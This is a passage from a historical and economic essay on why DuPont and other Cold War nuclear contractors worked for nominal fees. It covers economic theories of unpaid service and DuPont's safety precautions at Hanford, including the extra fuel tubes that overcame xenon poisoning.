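DuPont's departure led to a dispute that shows how much money depended on the promise to pay all costs. The company wanted the government to cover $75 million in severance pay for its 6,500 employees at Savannah River, an average of about $11,500 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Wants $75 Million in Severance for 6,500 Who Aren’t Losing Jobs* (1988) reports that the new operator, Westinghouse, planned to hire all but 37 of them at similar pay.

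The Energy Department's inspector general called the severance pay a windfall for people who would keep the same jobs and offices. DuPont replied that it had long paid severance even when employees moved straight to another company. It had stopped letting workers earn further severance credit in 1985, but argued that it could not take back what they had already earned. The contract required the government to pay DuPont's costs, and DuPont considered severance one of them.

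John Herrington, the Secretary of Energy, suggested that DuPont pay the $75 million itself as a "fair exchange" for escaping the risks of the plant. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, rejected the idea, saying it went against the principles the two sides had followed for 38 years. An ordinary contractor could have offset such a loss with decades of fees, but DuPont's fee was one dollar, so paying would have left it tens of millions of dollars worse off for its long service.

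DuPont paid employees about $80 million in severance and holiday pay as it handed over the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Most stayed on with Westinghouse, while about 1,200 retired.

### DuPont's reasons for leaving

DuPont told the government in February 1987 that it was unlikely to renew its contract, and announced the decision publicly that October. It gave three reasons. Other companies now had the expertise that had made it unique in 1950. The government seemed less willing to give contractors complete protection from liability, which DuPont called "critical to us". Finally, making nuclear weapons was becoming more controversial, and the companies involved were facing more criticism. Heckert told employees that he expected this trend to accelerate.

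The first reason is true but explains little on its own, because other companies had been able to run large reactors for many years while DuPont kept renewing its contract. It does show that DuPont still saw the work as a duty that only it could perform. Once the government could hire another company, the original justification for working without profit was gone.

The worry about liability was well founded. In August 1988 Congress renewed the indemnity for the Energy Department's contractors but also allowed the department to fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. A company with a one-dollar fee would have had to pay any fine out of its other businesses. The law did not exempt DuPont, but it did exempt several universities and, by name, AT&T's work at Sandia, so the fines cannot explain why AT&T left.

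Some Energy Department officials thought DuPont had left out its real reason. Unnamed officials claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates* that the company had realised the plant's accumulated defects would soon cause a major controversy. Herrington had asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the department's reactors in May 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl disaster. By August its experts were studying DuPont's internal documents, and the company gave its first warning the following February. The Academy published a highly critical report days after DuPont's public announcement.

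This timing fits the officials' account, but DuPont could have foreseen trouble without secret knowledge. Chernobyl had made old reactors a political problem, and the company knew that outside experts were reading its files. The officials also had an interest in blaming DuPont, because the Academy had largely faulted the department's poor supervision. In October 1988 the department had to admit that DuPont had reported earlier reactor accidents that department officials claimed not to have known about, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

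Even if the officials were right, their account differs less from DuPont's than they implied. DuPont said openly that it was leaving partly because of growing criticism. The officials complained that the company had not explained how much of that criticism the plant's condition was likely to attract.

### What the AEC paid other companies

The AEC paid other companies fees for similar work, so neither secrecy nor danger required contractors to work without one. Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Its contract fixed the fee at $330,000 for the year to June 1953, paid monthly. The fee had to cover Dow's general head-office costs as well as its profit, in line with the Navy's strict approach during the war.

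Union Carbide, which had run K-25 for a fixed fee since the war, stayed at Oak Ridge and took over the research laboratory there. The Silas Mason company assembled weapons at an Army plant in Iowa for $189,600 a year.

| Contractor | Site | Fee | Years there |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Hanford | Probably $1 | 1946–68 |
| AT&T | Sandia | None | 1949–93 |
| DuPont | Savannah River | $1 | 1950–89 |
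| Union Carbide | Oak Ridge | Fixed fee | 1943–84 |
| Dow Chemical | Rocky Flats | $330,000 in 1952–53 | 1951–75 |

Dow's fee at Rocky Flats suggests that AT&T gave up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year rather than many millions. Rocky Flats had 928 contractor employees in mid-1953, so Dow's fee came to about $356 per employee. At that rate, the fee for Sandia, with 1,742 employees, would have been about $620,000 a year. The comparison is crude because Rocky Flats was a factory and Sandia was mainly a laboratory.

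The AEC's contract with Associated Universities, the non-profit group of universities that ran Brookhaven, repaid all direct and indirect costs without a fee. In January 1948 the AEC proposed to use a similar clause in other no-profit research contracts, and this became a precedent for Sandia. But AT&T was a profit-making company, and the AEC treated it like a group of universities only because Leroy Wilson insisted.

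The AEC seems to have paid companies fees out of habit rather than under a firm rule. McCormack wanted AT&T to take a fee, and the AEC negotiated Dow's year by year. DuPont and AT&T refused a fee on their own initiative, and the AEC agreed because it wanted those particular companies. The type of work cannot explain the difference, since DuPont made plutonium for a dollar while Dow shaped it into bomb parts for a fee.

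DuPont and AT&T did different jobs, but both were very large companies that could do without the money, and both were defending themselves against antitrust suits when they accepted their contracts. Union Carbide and Dow were also large, so wealth alone did not lead a company to refuse a fee. Only two cases are firm, too few to conclude that antitrust pressure led companies to refuse one, but both DuPont and AT&T had more reason than most to show that they were not profiting from weapons.

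### Did working for nothing make it easier to leave?

A contractor that earns no profit might be expected to leave as soon as the work threatens its reputation, since bad publicity can harm its other businesses. DuPont in 1987 is the best example. It named public criticism among its reasons for leaving, and it had much more to lose from a scandal over its reactors than its one-dollar fee.

The rest of the evidence fits less well. General Electric left when the AEC needed less plutonium, and AT&T's departure had more to do with changes in its own business. The University of California, which also had no ordinary fee, kept its laboratories through two decades of protest from its own professors. DuPont itself stayed for 38 years, through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station and the protests against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s.

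Contractors that earned fees also left. Dow left Rocky Flats after about 24 years, and Union Carbide left Oak Ridge after about 41. AT&T stayed longer than either, and DuPont stayed longer than Dow but not quite as long as Union Carbide. Five companies are far too few to show whether working without profit made contractors stay longer.

It is still reasonable to make a more limited claim than that a nominal fee makes a company leave when criticism begins. The fee gives the government very little to offer a company that has decided the work is no longer worth the trouble. Patterson faced this problem at Hanford in 1945. By 1987 an appeal to duty would have been even weaker, because DuPont had already served for nearly four decades and other companies could do the job.

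The Associated Press' *Nuclear Arms Plant Operator Offered Bonuses* reports that the Energy Department gave Westinghouse a guaranteed base fee and the chance to earn about $7 million more in its first six months. The department did not look for another company willing to work for a dollar.

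## How could giving up profit change the way a contractor behaves?

A fixed fee does not reward a contractor for being careful, whether the fee is one dollar or ten million. The contractor earns the same amount whether or not it installs a second set of pumps, and whether it rushes a test or repeats it. If refusing a profit made DuPont more careful at Hanford, it must have done so in some way other than changing what the company earned from each decision.

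Economists have studied whether working without profit attracts a different kind of contractor, changes what outsiders think of the contractor, preserves its staff's sense of duty, or takes away its owners' reason to skimp. Most of this research is about individuals or non-profit organisations, so it does not always apply to a large company with shareholders.

### Attracting contractors that care about the work

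*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) analyses an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries. The employer pays a fixed wage and can add a bonus if the project succeeds. Some workers want only money, but others, such as doctors committed to saving lives, also value the project's success, especially when they share the employer's mission.

Let π be the value of success to the employer, and θ its value to the worker apart from any pay. If the employer values success more than the worker does, and the worker has no better job to go to, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2. The worker's effort, which in this model equals the chance of success, is the bonus plus θ. If π is 0.6, a worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A worker with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but succeeds 40 per cent of the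 time.

Cutting either worker's bonus would reduce that worker's effort. The second worker does better only because he or she cares about the project, so comparing the two workers doesn't show that smaller bonuses produce better work.

The fixed wage has no effect on effort in this model, and a contractor's fixed fee works like the wage, so lowering DuPont's fee would not have made it try harder. A low fee could help only by changing which company took the job.

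Besley and Ghatak assume that employers know which workers are motivated. When employers don't know, low pay might separate motivated applicants from the rest. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) mentions the argument that relatively low military pay selects true patriots over mercenaries.

A low fee screens out only companies that want to profit from the contract itself, not those that expect to gain in some other way. General Electric got a reactor laboratory when it took over Hanford, and AT&T was facing an antitrust suit when it accepted Sandia. Groves chose DuPont for its skill, not for its willingness to accept a low fee. DuPont refused the profit after he had picked it, so the refusal is at most a clue to what sort of company it was.

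Caring about the mission is also different from caring about safety. At Hanford the mission was to make plutonium quickly, and a contractor devoted to it might have accepted dangers that a less committed company would have refused. Besley and Ghatak warn that an organisation whose members share a mission can become conservative and hard to change. A plant whose staff believed in production might have resisted an order to slow down.

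The model applies better to a contractor's staff than to its shareholders. DuPont's engineers decided how thick to make the shielding, and they could have been just as devoted to the work if the company had taken a fee. Besley and Ghatak think that motivated workers can also gather in a profit-making firm, and give the Body Shop, a cosmetics company, as an example.

### What outsiders conclude from a refusal

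Bénabou and Tirole assume that people want others to think them public-spirited and not greedy. Observers see a good deed but not its motive. They can attribute an unpaid deed to public spirit, but payment makes the deed weaker evidence of character because the person may have done it for the money.

In a simple version of the model, where public spirit and love of money are unrelated, observers give a good deed a weight of 1/(1 + k²y²) as evidence of public spirit. Here y is the size of the reward, and k is how much people differ in their love of money relative to how much they differ in public spirit. If k is 1, the weight falls from 1 with no reward to one half with a reward of 1, and to one fifth with a reward of 2. A payment can therefore reduce the total number of good deeds, because it may attract fewer people than the number who stop once they can no longer earn respect.

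The model also helps explain why a company might prefer no fee to a small one. Observers can start to see a deed as a sign of greed when it goes from costing money to making money. Bénabou and Tirole point out that this change happens when the payment covers the person's costs, which may be well above zero. For a contractor, the equivalent is the fee that just covers its unpaid expenses. This fee was close to zero for DuPont, whose overhead the government repaid, but higher for Dow at Rocky Flats.

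Refusing a payment can backfire, however. In one extreme version of the model, some people care only about their image and the rest don't care about it at all. Those in the first group accept the payment, because refusing it would reveal their motive. Critics could likewise have read DuPont's refusal as an attempt to improve its image, and Carpenter later admitted that it had not been entirely unselfish. Publicity also has diminishing returns when people differ in how much they care about their image. In one case Bénabou and Tirole work out, eight times as much publicity only doubles its benefit to society.

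The model explains why someone would take on a public task, not how carefully they would perform it. The two could be connected, since a company that gives up profit for the sake of its reputation has shown that it values that reputation, which an accident would damage. But a company that takes a fee may value its reputation just as much. It is also unclear whether the public would judge an unpaid contractor more harshly after an accident, for failing at a service it had boasted about, or more kindly, for having tried to help.

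A company that fears for its reputation also has a reason to hide its mistakes. Being careful includes reporting faults, but a report can cause the scandal that the company hoped to avoid by refusing a profit. Concern for reputation could therefore have made DuPont more careful in running its reactors but less open about their defects.

### Whether payment displaces duty

In 1970 Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued that paying blood donors could reduce the supply. Bénabou and Tirole describe a later experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 per cent of the women agreed. When the experimenters offered about $7, only 30 per cent did, but 53 per cent agreed when they could give the money to charity.

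Among the men, by contrast, the rate rose from 28 to 37 per cent with payment, though the increase was too small to be statistically significant. Payment therefore discouraged many of the women without clearly affecting the men, which gives little basis for predicting how it would affect a company.

The best-known experiment on the subject, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels, about $2.70, per child. The researchers removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week and kept counting for four more weeks.

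| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them treat the extra time as a service they could buy. If so, removing the fine did not bring back the guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

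A later attempt to repeat the result failed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral view of lateness in the way the original study had suggested. People may not act as they predict in a survey, so this does not refute the Haifa study, but it is a good reason not to draw a general rule about money and duty from one small fine at six day-care centres.

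In another experiment, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. One group was promised nothing extra, while the others were promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The 0.10-shekel group did worse than all the others, including the group promised nothing extra. According to an analysis quoted by Decision Science News, its median score was 24, compared with 37 in the 1-shekel group. But scores varied more widely within each group, with up to 34 answers between the best and worst students.

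Like other fixed fees, DuPont's dollar did not depend on how well the company did. It is therefore closer to the flat sum received by the students with no extra payment than to the insulting 0.10 shekels that others earned for each correct answer. Gneezy and Rustichini did not compare a large flat sum with a small one, so their experiment cannot show whether DuPont would have worked worse for a flat $10 million. The experiment is more relevant to fees that rise with performance.

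These results are also hard to apply to a company, because the people whose sense of duty is at stake may not know about the fee. The Hanford contract was secret, so few of DuPont's engineers can have known during the war that the company's fee was one dollar. The fee could still affect them through their managers. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the idea that people take a payment rule as a signal of an activity's purpose. An executive who has to earn a fee may give a plant manager different orders than an executive who has only been asked to serve the country.

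### Whether the owners can keep what they save

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, ask why anyone would start an organisation that cannot pay out its profits. They answer that customers may trust it more. They consider a seller who is paid before choosing the quality, which no court can check. The owner of an ordinary firm can keep whatever he saves by cutting quality. The head of a non-profit has to spend the savings inside the organisation, perhaps on better offices or longer holidays, and usually values these less than cash.

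Suppose that skipping an inspection saves $100,000 but harms the reputation and conscience of the person in charge by the equivalent of $70,000. The owner of an ordinary firm comes out $30,000 ahead and skips it. The head of a non-profit can take the savings only as office comforts, which are worth 60 cents on the dollar to him, so he would gain less than he lost and carries out the inspection. Glaeser and Shleifer mention evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than non-profit ones, since drugs are a cheap way to keep patients calm.

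This argument applies only if cutting quality hurts the customer, saves the seller money, and also harms the seller in some other way, such as by damaging its reputation. At Hanford, cutting quality would not have saved DuPont money. If DuPont had skipped a $100,000 inspection, the government would have saved the $100,000, whether DuPont's fee was one dollar or ten million. DuPont also remained an ordinary company that could pay out the profits from its other work.

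The University of California kept part of its wartime surplus from overhead payments, while DuPont had to return any overhead money it did not spend. The university therefore had more to gain from spending little on administration, even though it was the non-profit of the two.

Some critics dispute the claim that a ban on distributing profits is essential. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites Compartamos and BancoSol, profit-making institutions that helped expand access to capital in developing countries. Non-profits can also serve insiders instead of the public. In separate work on non-profit governance, Glaeser found significant signs that elite workers had captured the organisations he examined. He thought that they still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. A weapons laboratory faced far less competition.

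### What indemnity and secrecy do to a precaution

Reputation, indemnity and the fee can all affect the same decision, and a simple formula shows how they combine. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from any contract. A contractor interested only in its own gains and losses will take a precaution if

Δp × [qR + (1 − i)D] > s

Here Δp is the fall in the chance of an accident, q is the chance that an accident becomes known, and R is the loss to the contractor's reputation if it does. D is the damage, i is the share of it that the government will pay, and s is the fee the contractor loses through delay. The direct cost of the precaution does not appear because the government repays it.

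Suppose an extra month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $300 million of damage and, if people heard about it, cost the contractor $80 million in reputation. The contractor's ordinary fee starts only when the plant opens, so a month's delay costs it $1 million.

| Fee | Share of damage the government pays | Chance the accident becomes known | Value of the test to the contractor | Fee lost | Does it test? |
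|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100% | $3.8 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Ordinary | All | 100% | $800,000 | $1 million | No |
| Nominal | All | 100% | $800,000 | $1 at most | Yes |
| Ordinary | All | 10% | $80,000 | $1 million | No |
| Nominal | All | 10% | $80,000 | $1 at most | Yes |

The indemnity does the most harm in this example, because it removes $3 million of the $3.8 million that the test would otherwise be worth to the contractor. The government could change the decision without withdrawing all of its protection. If it paid 90 per cent of the damage and the accident was certain to become known, the test would be worth $1.1 million to the contractor, and even the company with the ordinary fee would run it.

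Secrecy matters much more once the government has promised to pay for everything, since reputation is then all the contractor has left to lose. Without an indemnity, the test would still be worth about $3.1 million even if there were only a 10 per cent chance of the accident becoming known. (This assumes that the company pays for the damage whether or not the public hears of it. People who do not know what has hurt them cannot make a claim, so secrecy may work rather like an indemnity.)

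A nominal fee does not guarantee that the contractor will test. A contractor working for a dollar tests in every case, but in the last row testing is worth only $80,000 to it, and another cost of delay could outweigh that. If another month at the plant kept its engineers away from company research worth $100,000, it would skip the test too. DuPont had other uses for its engineers and wanted to leave Hanford, so it may have faced such a cost.

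The assumed $1 million loss also favors the case for a nominal fee. If the government pays the full fee whatever the opening date, a delay costs the contractor nothing, and a company earning $10 million has the same reason to test as one earning one dollar. Even a fee tied to operation could be too small to matter. At Tennessee Eastman's rates, a month's delay in starting all nine racetracks at Y-12 would have cost the company $60,500. With that loss in the example, the contractor with the ordinary fee would have tested in every row.

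A fee can even make a contractor more careful, because it gives the company something to lose. Suppose a contractor expects another $10 million in fees but would lose the contract after a known accident. The risk of losing those fees adds $100,000 to the value of the test. McCormack had a similar reason for wanting AT&T to take a fee at Sandia.

The formula treats the chance that an accident becomes public as fixed, but a contractor can often change it. In the example, a company that could cut this chance from 100 to 10 per cent after an accident would reduce its expected reputational loss by $72 million. A contractor that cares more about its reputation therefore has more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to hide them.

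The formula also leaves out managers' consciences. Those who live near a reactor, or who know the people working in it, may take precautions that don't improve the company's profits or reputation.

### What each explanation predicts

If DuPont refused a profit because it was unusually conscientious, it should also have been careful at the powder plants where it took an ordinary fee. Changing its fee should have made little difference to its behavior as long as the same people stayed in charge. General Electric might have run Hanford differently even for the same one-dollar fee, because it had wanted a reactor laboratory.

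If DuPont was protecting its reputation, it should have worked hardest to prevent accidents that nobody could hide, such as an explosion that forced people for miles around to evacuate. It should have put less effort into preventing slow leaks and been more willing to repair a fault than to tell the public about it. The university had less control over Los Alamos, so any concern it had for its reputation should have had less effect there.

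A fee replaced unpaid service at Savannah River in 1989 and at the university's laboratories in 1992. If payment displaces duty, conduct should have worsened at these sites after the change. If the Haifa result carries over, removing the fee would not have reversed the decline. Union Carbide had earned a fee at Oak Ridge from the start, so conduct there should not have shown a similar change.

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument gives little reason to expect that DuPont built better reactors than a company with an ordinary fixed fee would have, because the government kept the savings in either case. Any skimping should have occurred where a contractor could keep unspent money, such as in the university's supervision of its laboratories.

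If indemnity and secrecy mattered most, contractors that earned a profit and those that did not should have behaved similarly while the government indemnified them and kept their work secret. Both should have become more careful once outsiders could see their work. In 1988 Congress gave the Energy Department the power to fine contractors but exempted Sandia, so that power should have had more effect at Savannah River than at Sandia.

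## Did contractors without a profit take more care?

DuPont took great care at Hanford to prevent sudden accidents and anything that might stop the reactors from working. It took fewer precautions against slow releases of radioactivity, which reached neighbours who did not know about them. Contractors that earned fees had a broadly similar record, and most of DuPont's precautions have better explanations than its one-dollar fee.

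### An empty site

Groves set the requirements for the plutonium site in December 1942, after consulting the Chicago scientists and DuPont's engineers. He wanted a rectangle of about 12 by 16 miles for the reactors and chemical plants, with no town of 1,000 people within 20 miles and no main road or railway within 10. The workers' village had to be at least 10 miles upwind. Two DuPont engineers and an Army officer, Franklin Matthias, spent Christmas week inspecting possible sites in the West. By 2 January the engineers had recommended Hanford, which had cold water, cheap land and plenty of electricity.

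The planners then went well beyond some of these minimum distances. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the village would be about 26 miles from the nearest reactor, and the reactors six or seven miles apart. The government bought or leased about 600 square miles. No American company has since built a commercial reactor with as much empty land around it.

Greenewalt also worried that a temperature inversion, in which a layer of warm air holds cooler air near the ground, could trap radioactive gas and endanger the town of Pasco, 33 miles from the nearest reactor. He asked for more weather data before deciding exactly where to put the reactors. The engineers planned large basins to hold the cooling water for some hours, so that short-lived radioactivity could decay before the water went back into the Columbia River. The Army paid for research on whether the remaining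 radioactivity would harm the salmon.

These precautions show that people at Hanford took the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence about DuPont in particular. The Nuclear Museum credits the site criteria to the Chicago scientists as well as to DuPont's engineers. Groves had the final say, and he also wanted an isolated site for secrecy. The government paid for all the land, so even with an ordinary fee DuPont would have had no financial reason to prefer a smaller site.

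### Moving the pilot reactor

The pilot reactor is better evidence, because DuPont made that decision itself and annoyed an important colleague by doing so. Compton planned to put the reactor in the Argonne Forest, about 20 miles west of central Chicago. In January 1943 Greenewalt and Roger Williams, another DuPont manager, checked the local population and found about 100 people within one mile of the site and 8,750 within five.

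They then asked John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with DuPont on behalf of the Chicago laboratory, how bad an accident could be. He told them that vaporised uranium fuel could spread lethal radiation for five miles. Williams decided to move the reactor to the Army's land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where mountain ridges separated it from the surrounding towns.

Compton had said that Argonne was safe, and DuPont did not consult him before the move. Greenewalt expected hard feelings and called it "a nasty situation badly handled". The pilot plant would now run for about nine months before Hanford opened, instead of eleven at Argonne, so DuPont would have less chance to learn from it.

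DuPont also considered its own interests. On 31 December, Greenewalt wrote that the company should build the pilot plant but not run it, because of the hazard and the liability. If the University of Chicago ran it, DuPont's people could train there under the university's responsibility. "We get what we want and duck liability," he wrote. DuPont did not sign its pilot plant contract until 8 January, so he may not yet have known how far the government would protect the company there.

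The Army accepted this division of the work. The university ran the pilot reactor from November 1943, also for no fee and with government protection against claims. According to the Manhattan District, the Chicago staff had to approve every design feature because DuPont was reluctant to accept responsibility for whether the design was adequate.

The move to Tennessee is the best evidence that DuPont's managers cared about people outside the plant. A company afraid of being blamed would also prefer a remote site, so the move could be a sign of concern for the neighbours, for DuPont, or for both. But DuPont could have avoided blame more easily by leaving the choice of site to Compton, who had vouched for Argonne and whose laboratory was going to run the reactor. Overruling him made DuPont more responsible for the reactor's location.

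### Protection against losing the cooling water

DuPont feared a loss of cooling water more than any other accident at Hanford. The reactor would still need cooling after the chain reaction stopped, because the radioactive material in the fuel would keep producing heat, at first about a tenth as much as at full power. The memorandum called for reserve water in overhead tanks, two sets of pumps with independent power supplies, and safety rods that could drop into the reactor in about a second and a half.

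The National Park Service's *Hanford* describes DuPont's backup cooling systems and the more than 5,000 instruments operators used to monitor the reactor. On 10 March 1945 a Japanese balloon carrying an incendiary bomb hit a power line and cut off Hanford's outside electricity for two minutes. The reactors shut down without damage.

Operators also made 70 emergency shutdowns in the first four months at the B reactor, 21 at D and 8 at F. The falling numbers suggest that the staff were learning quickly, and the 70 shutdowns at B show that the pressure to produce plutonium had not led them to disable the safety circuits.

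### Who added the extra fuel tubes?

Each reactor was a block of graphite with aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held the uranium fuel and carried the cooling water past it. The memorandum of September 1943 described a reactor with about 1,500 tubes, but the finished reactors had 2,004.

The smaller number came from Eugene Wigner, the Chicago physicist who led the design of the water-cooled reactor. In a letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, one of Wigner's colleagues recalled that Compton had told them in the spring of 1942 to manage with 200 tons of uranium. That was enough for about 1,500 tubes. By the time DuPont joined the project, much more uranium was available, so the company could use the extra 50 tons or so that the larger reactor needed.

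People who were there disagreed about who deserved the credit. George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that he and Greenewalt had agreed early on to keep a reserve beyond the Chicago design, in case something went wrong. According to another of the museum's pages, Wheeler urged the change. Wigner's colleague wrote in the letter that Volney Wilson, a Chicago physicist, remembered Enrico Fermi suggesting the number 2,004, and that Wheeler said Graves had made the decision.

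These accounts are fairly consistent if the physicists proposed a larger reactor and Graves, with Greenewalt's support, decided to build it. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, complains that histories have largely overlooked DuPont's engineers. He has a point, because some of the Chicago scientists opposed the extra tubes and, according to *The Manhattan Project*, complained that DuPont was too cautious. But Wheeler and Fermi also wanted a reserve, and they had no stake in DuPont's fee.

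Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, gives the best account of the timing in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. He and Graves took the proposal to DuPont's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon, when the blocks for the reactor's shield were about to leave the factory. The factory had to drill the extra holes before shipping the blocks, because a construction crew could not easily drill them at Hanford. The managers were only half convinced, but agreed when they learned the change would delay the blocks by about a week.

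Babcock gave no date, but DuPont probably made the final decision in late 1943 or early 1944, since the memorandum still gave the lower number in September. It may also be that 1,500 was roughly the number DuPont expected to use, with the rest as spares. The company built about 400 of the tubes without water fittings, which left some 1,600 ready for fuel.

### Why did DuPont want a reserve?

Nobody at DuPont had predicted the problem that the tubes eventually solved. Babcock told the managers that the design was slowly using up its spare neutrons. Neutrons keep a chain reaction going by splitting uranium atoms, so anything else that absorbs them makes the reaction harder to sustain. The engineers had enlarged some of the openings for instruments and safety rods, and the aluminium tubes had come out slightly thicker than planned. Each change was small, but none offset the others.

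Wheeler worried more specifically that, as fragments of split uranium atoms built up in the fuel, one kind might absorb a great many neutrons. He calculated that to cause serious trouble, a single kind would have to absorb them about three times as strongly as any material then known, which seemed unlikely.

He and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of such an effect in the pilot reactor, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to show it. Babcock decided not to insist on better measurements because he had to work with these people and didn't want to make enemies. According to the Manhattan District, the laboratory studied the problem and expected no serious difficulty. DuPont's margin of safety made up for a test that its own staff had not pursued.

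### How the tubes overcame xenon poisoning

Operators started the chain reaction in the B reactor on 26 September 1944. When they raised the power to nine megawatts, a small fraction of the planned 250, the reaction began to weaken. They pulled out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the reaction died anyway. Some hours later, the reaction could start again.

The engineers first suspected a leak. Wheeler noticed that the timing matched the decay of a radioactive substance and picked out three possible pairs of fission products. Babcock and his colleagues split into three groups to calculate how each pair would behave. The pair that matched the reactor's record was iodine-135 and its decay product, xenon-135. Walter Zinn, a Chicago physicist, soon confirmed the effect in another reactor at Argonne.

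Some of the fragments from splitting uranium become iodine-135. Half of this iodine turns into xenon-135 in less than seven hours, and half of the xenon decays in about nine. Xenon-135's neutron absorption was about twenty times the level at which Wheeler had begun to worry. At the start the reactor contained no xenon, so everything looked normal. As the iodine decayed, xenon built up and absorbed neutrons that would have split more uranium. The operators compensated by withdrawing the control rods until they were all the way out. The reaction then stopped and made no more iodine. It could restart once enough xenon had decayed.

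In a reactor that keeps running, the xenon levels off after a day or two, when decay and neutron absorption remove it as fast as the reactor makes it. Xenon that absorbs a neutron becomes xenon-136, which is harmless. The operators therefore needed enough spare neutrons to keep the reaction going at that level of xenon, and more fuel could supply them. Extra uranium in the outer tubes caught neutrons that would otherwise have escaped from the sides, and a larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons.

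Suppose that, without xenon, every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,020 in the next generation. If xenon absorbs 25 of them, 995 are left, and the reaction dies out. If more fuel raises the 1,020 to 1,030, then 1,005 are left after the xenon absorbs 25, and the operators can hold the power steady with the control rods. These figures are invented, but the real margin was about as small. Babcock recalled that the reactor's total reserve was about 2 per cent.

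DuPont's operators added fuel in stages and had loaded about 1,000 tubes by early October. By the end of November the reactor was running at 124 megawatts. Workers then fitted water connections to the 400 unfinished tubes. The reactor reached its full 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945, with 2,002 of its 2,004 tubes in use.

Babcock thought that without the extra tubes each reactor would probably have made no more than 100 grams of plutonium a day, not the planned 250. The extra fuel may therefore have saved the Army months. An earlier comic poem by a DuPont engineer, reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, has Graves roaring at his colleagues to "give it stuff to spare".

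The tubes were a precaution against the plant's failure and did nothing to protect workers or neighbours. DuPont would have wanted them whatever its fee.

The same is true of a dispute over workmanship. Fermi and Wigner thought that DuPont was slowing construction by insisting on very exact dimensions, while Matthias wanted to keep them. Groves asked Richard Tolman, a senior government scientist, to investigate. Tolman found that DuPont had already relaxed its standards in several places to save time, and recommended that it look for other places to do so.

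### How many workers did accidents injure?

The Army kept careful accident figures for the whole Manhattan District except Los Alamos. The District's employees and contractors worked about 548 million hours between January 1943 and June 1945. The table uses the District's figures to show the number of disabling injuries per million hours worked.

| Group | 1943 | 1944 | First half of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
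| **Construction** | | | |
| Manhattan District contractors | 8.43 | 6.50 | 5.31 |
| Other new military construction by the Corps of Engineers | 14.29 | 10.51 | 7.02 |
| Private firms reporting to the Department of Labor | 26.06 | 27.70 | Not available |
| **Operations** | | | |
| Manhattan District contractors | 11.75 | 8.09 | 6.78 |
| Army Ordnance Department | 8.00 | 6.50 | 4.30 |
| Private chemical industry | 10.10 | 10.24 | Not available |

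The District's safety record in construction was clearly good, although the rest of the Corps of Engineers had nearly caught up by 1945. Its record in running plants was more ordinary. The Ordnance Department, which was responsible for the Army's weapons and ammunition, had fewer injuries per hour in all three periods, though more deaths. In 1944 it had 0.06 deaths per million hours, compared with 0.03 for the District. Companies, including DuPont, ran many of the ordnance plants for ordinary fixed fees.

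The Nuclear Museum counts 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries at Hanford and Oak Ridge from 1943 to 1945. Construction workers accounted for 54 of the deaths. The Army estimated that 94 more people would have died at the national average rates. Many Hanford veterans remembered DuPont enforcing its safety rules strictly.

None of this shows that working without profit made a difference, because the District's totals combine DuPont with companies that took fees, such as Tennessee Eastman. The Army also required every main contractor, with or without a fee, to have a safety programme, and a full-time safety engineer if it employed 1,000 people or more. Builders also had to follow the Corps of Engineers' safety manual.

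The pattern continued under the AEC. According to Physics Today's *AEC's Safety Record*, the companies running its plants had 2.65 injuries per million hours in 1951, compared with 5.82 in the chemical industry the year before. General Electric had cut its injury rate at Hanford by 76 per cent in one year. Its fee was probably still one dollar, as in 1950, so a change in the fee is unlikely to explain the improvement.

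Accident rates also leave out the danger specific to this work. They include injuries from falls and crashes, but not a cancer that appears twenty years later in someone who lived near the plant.

### Radioactive iodine from the chemical plants

After the fuel came out of a reactor, workers dissolved it in acid to extract the plutonium. This released radioactive gas, which went up a tall stack and into the air. DuPont planned to store the fuel under water for two months before dissolving it, so that much of its radioactivity would decay.

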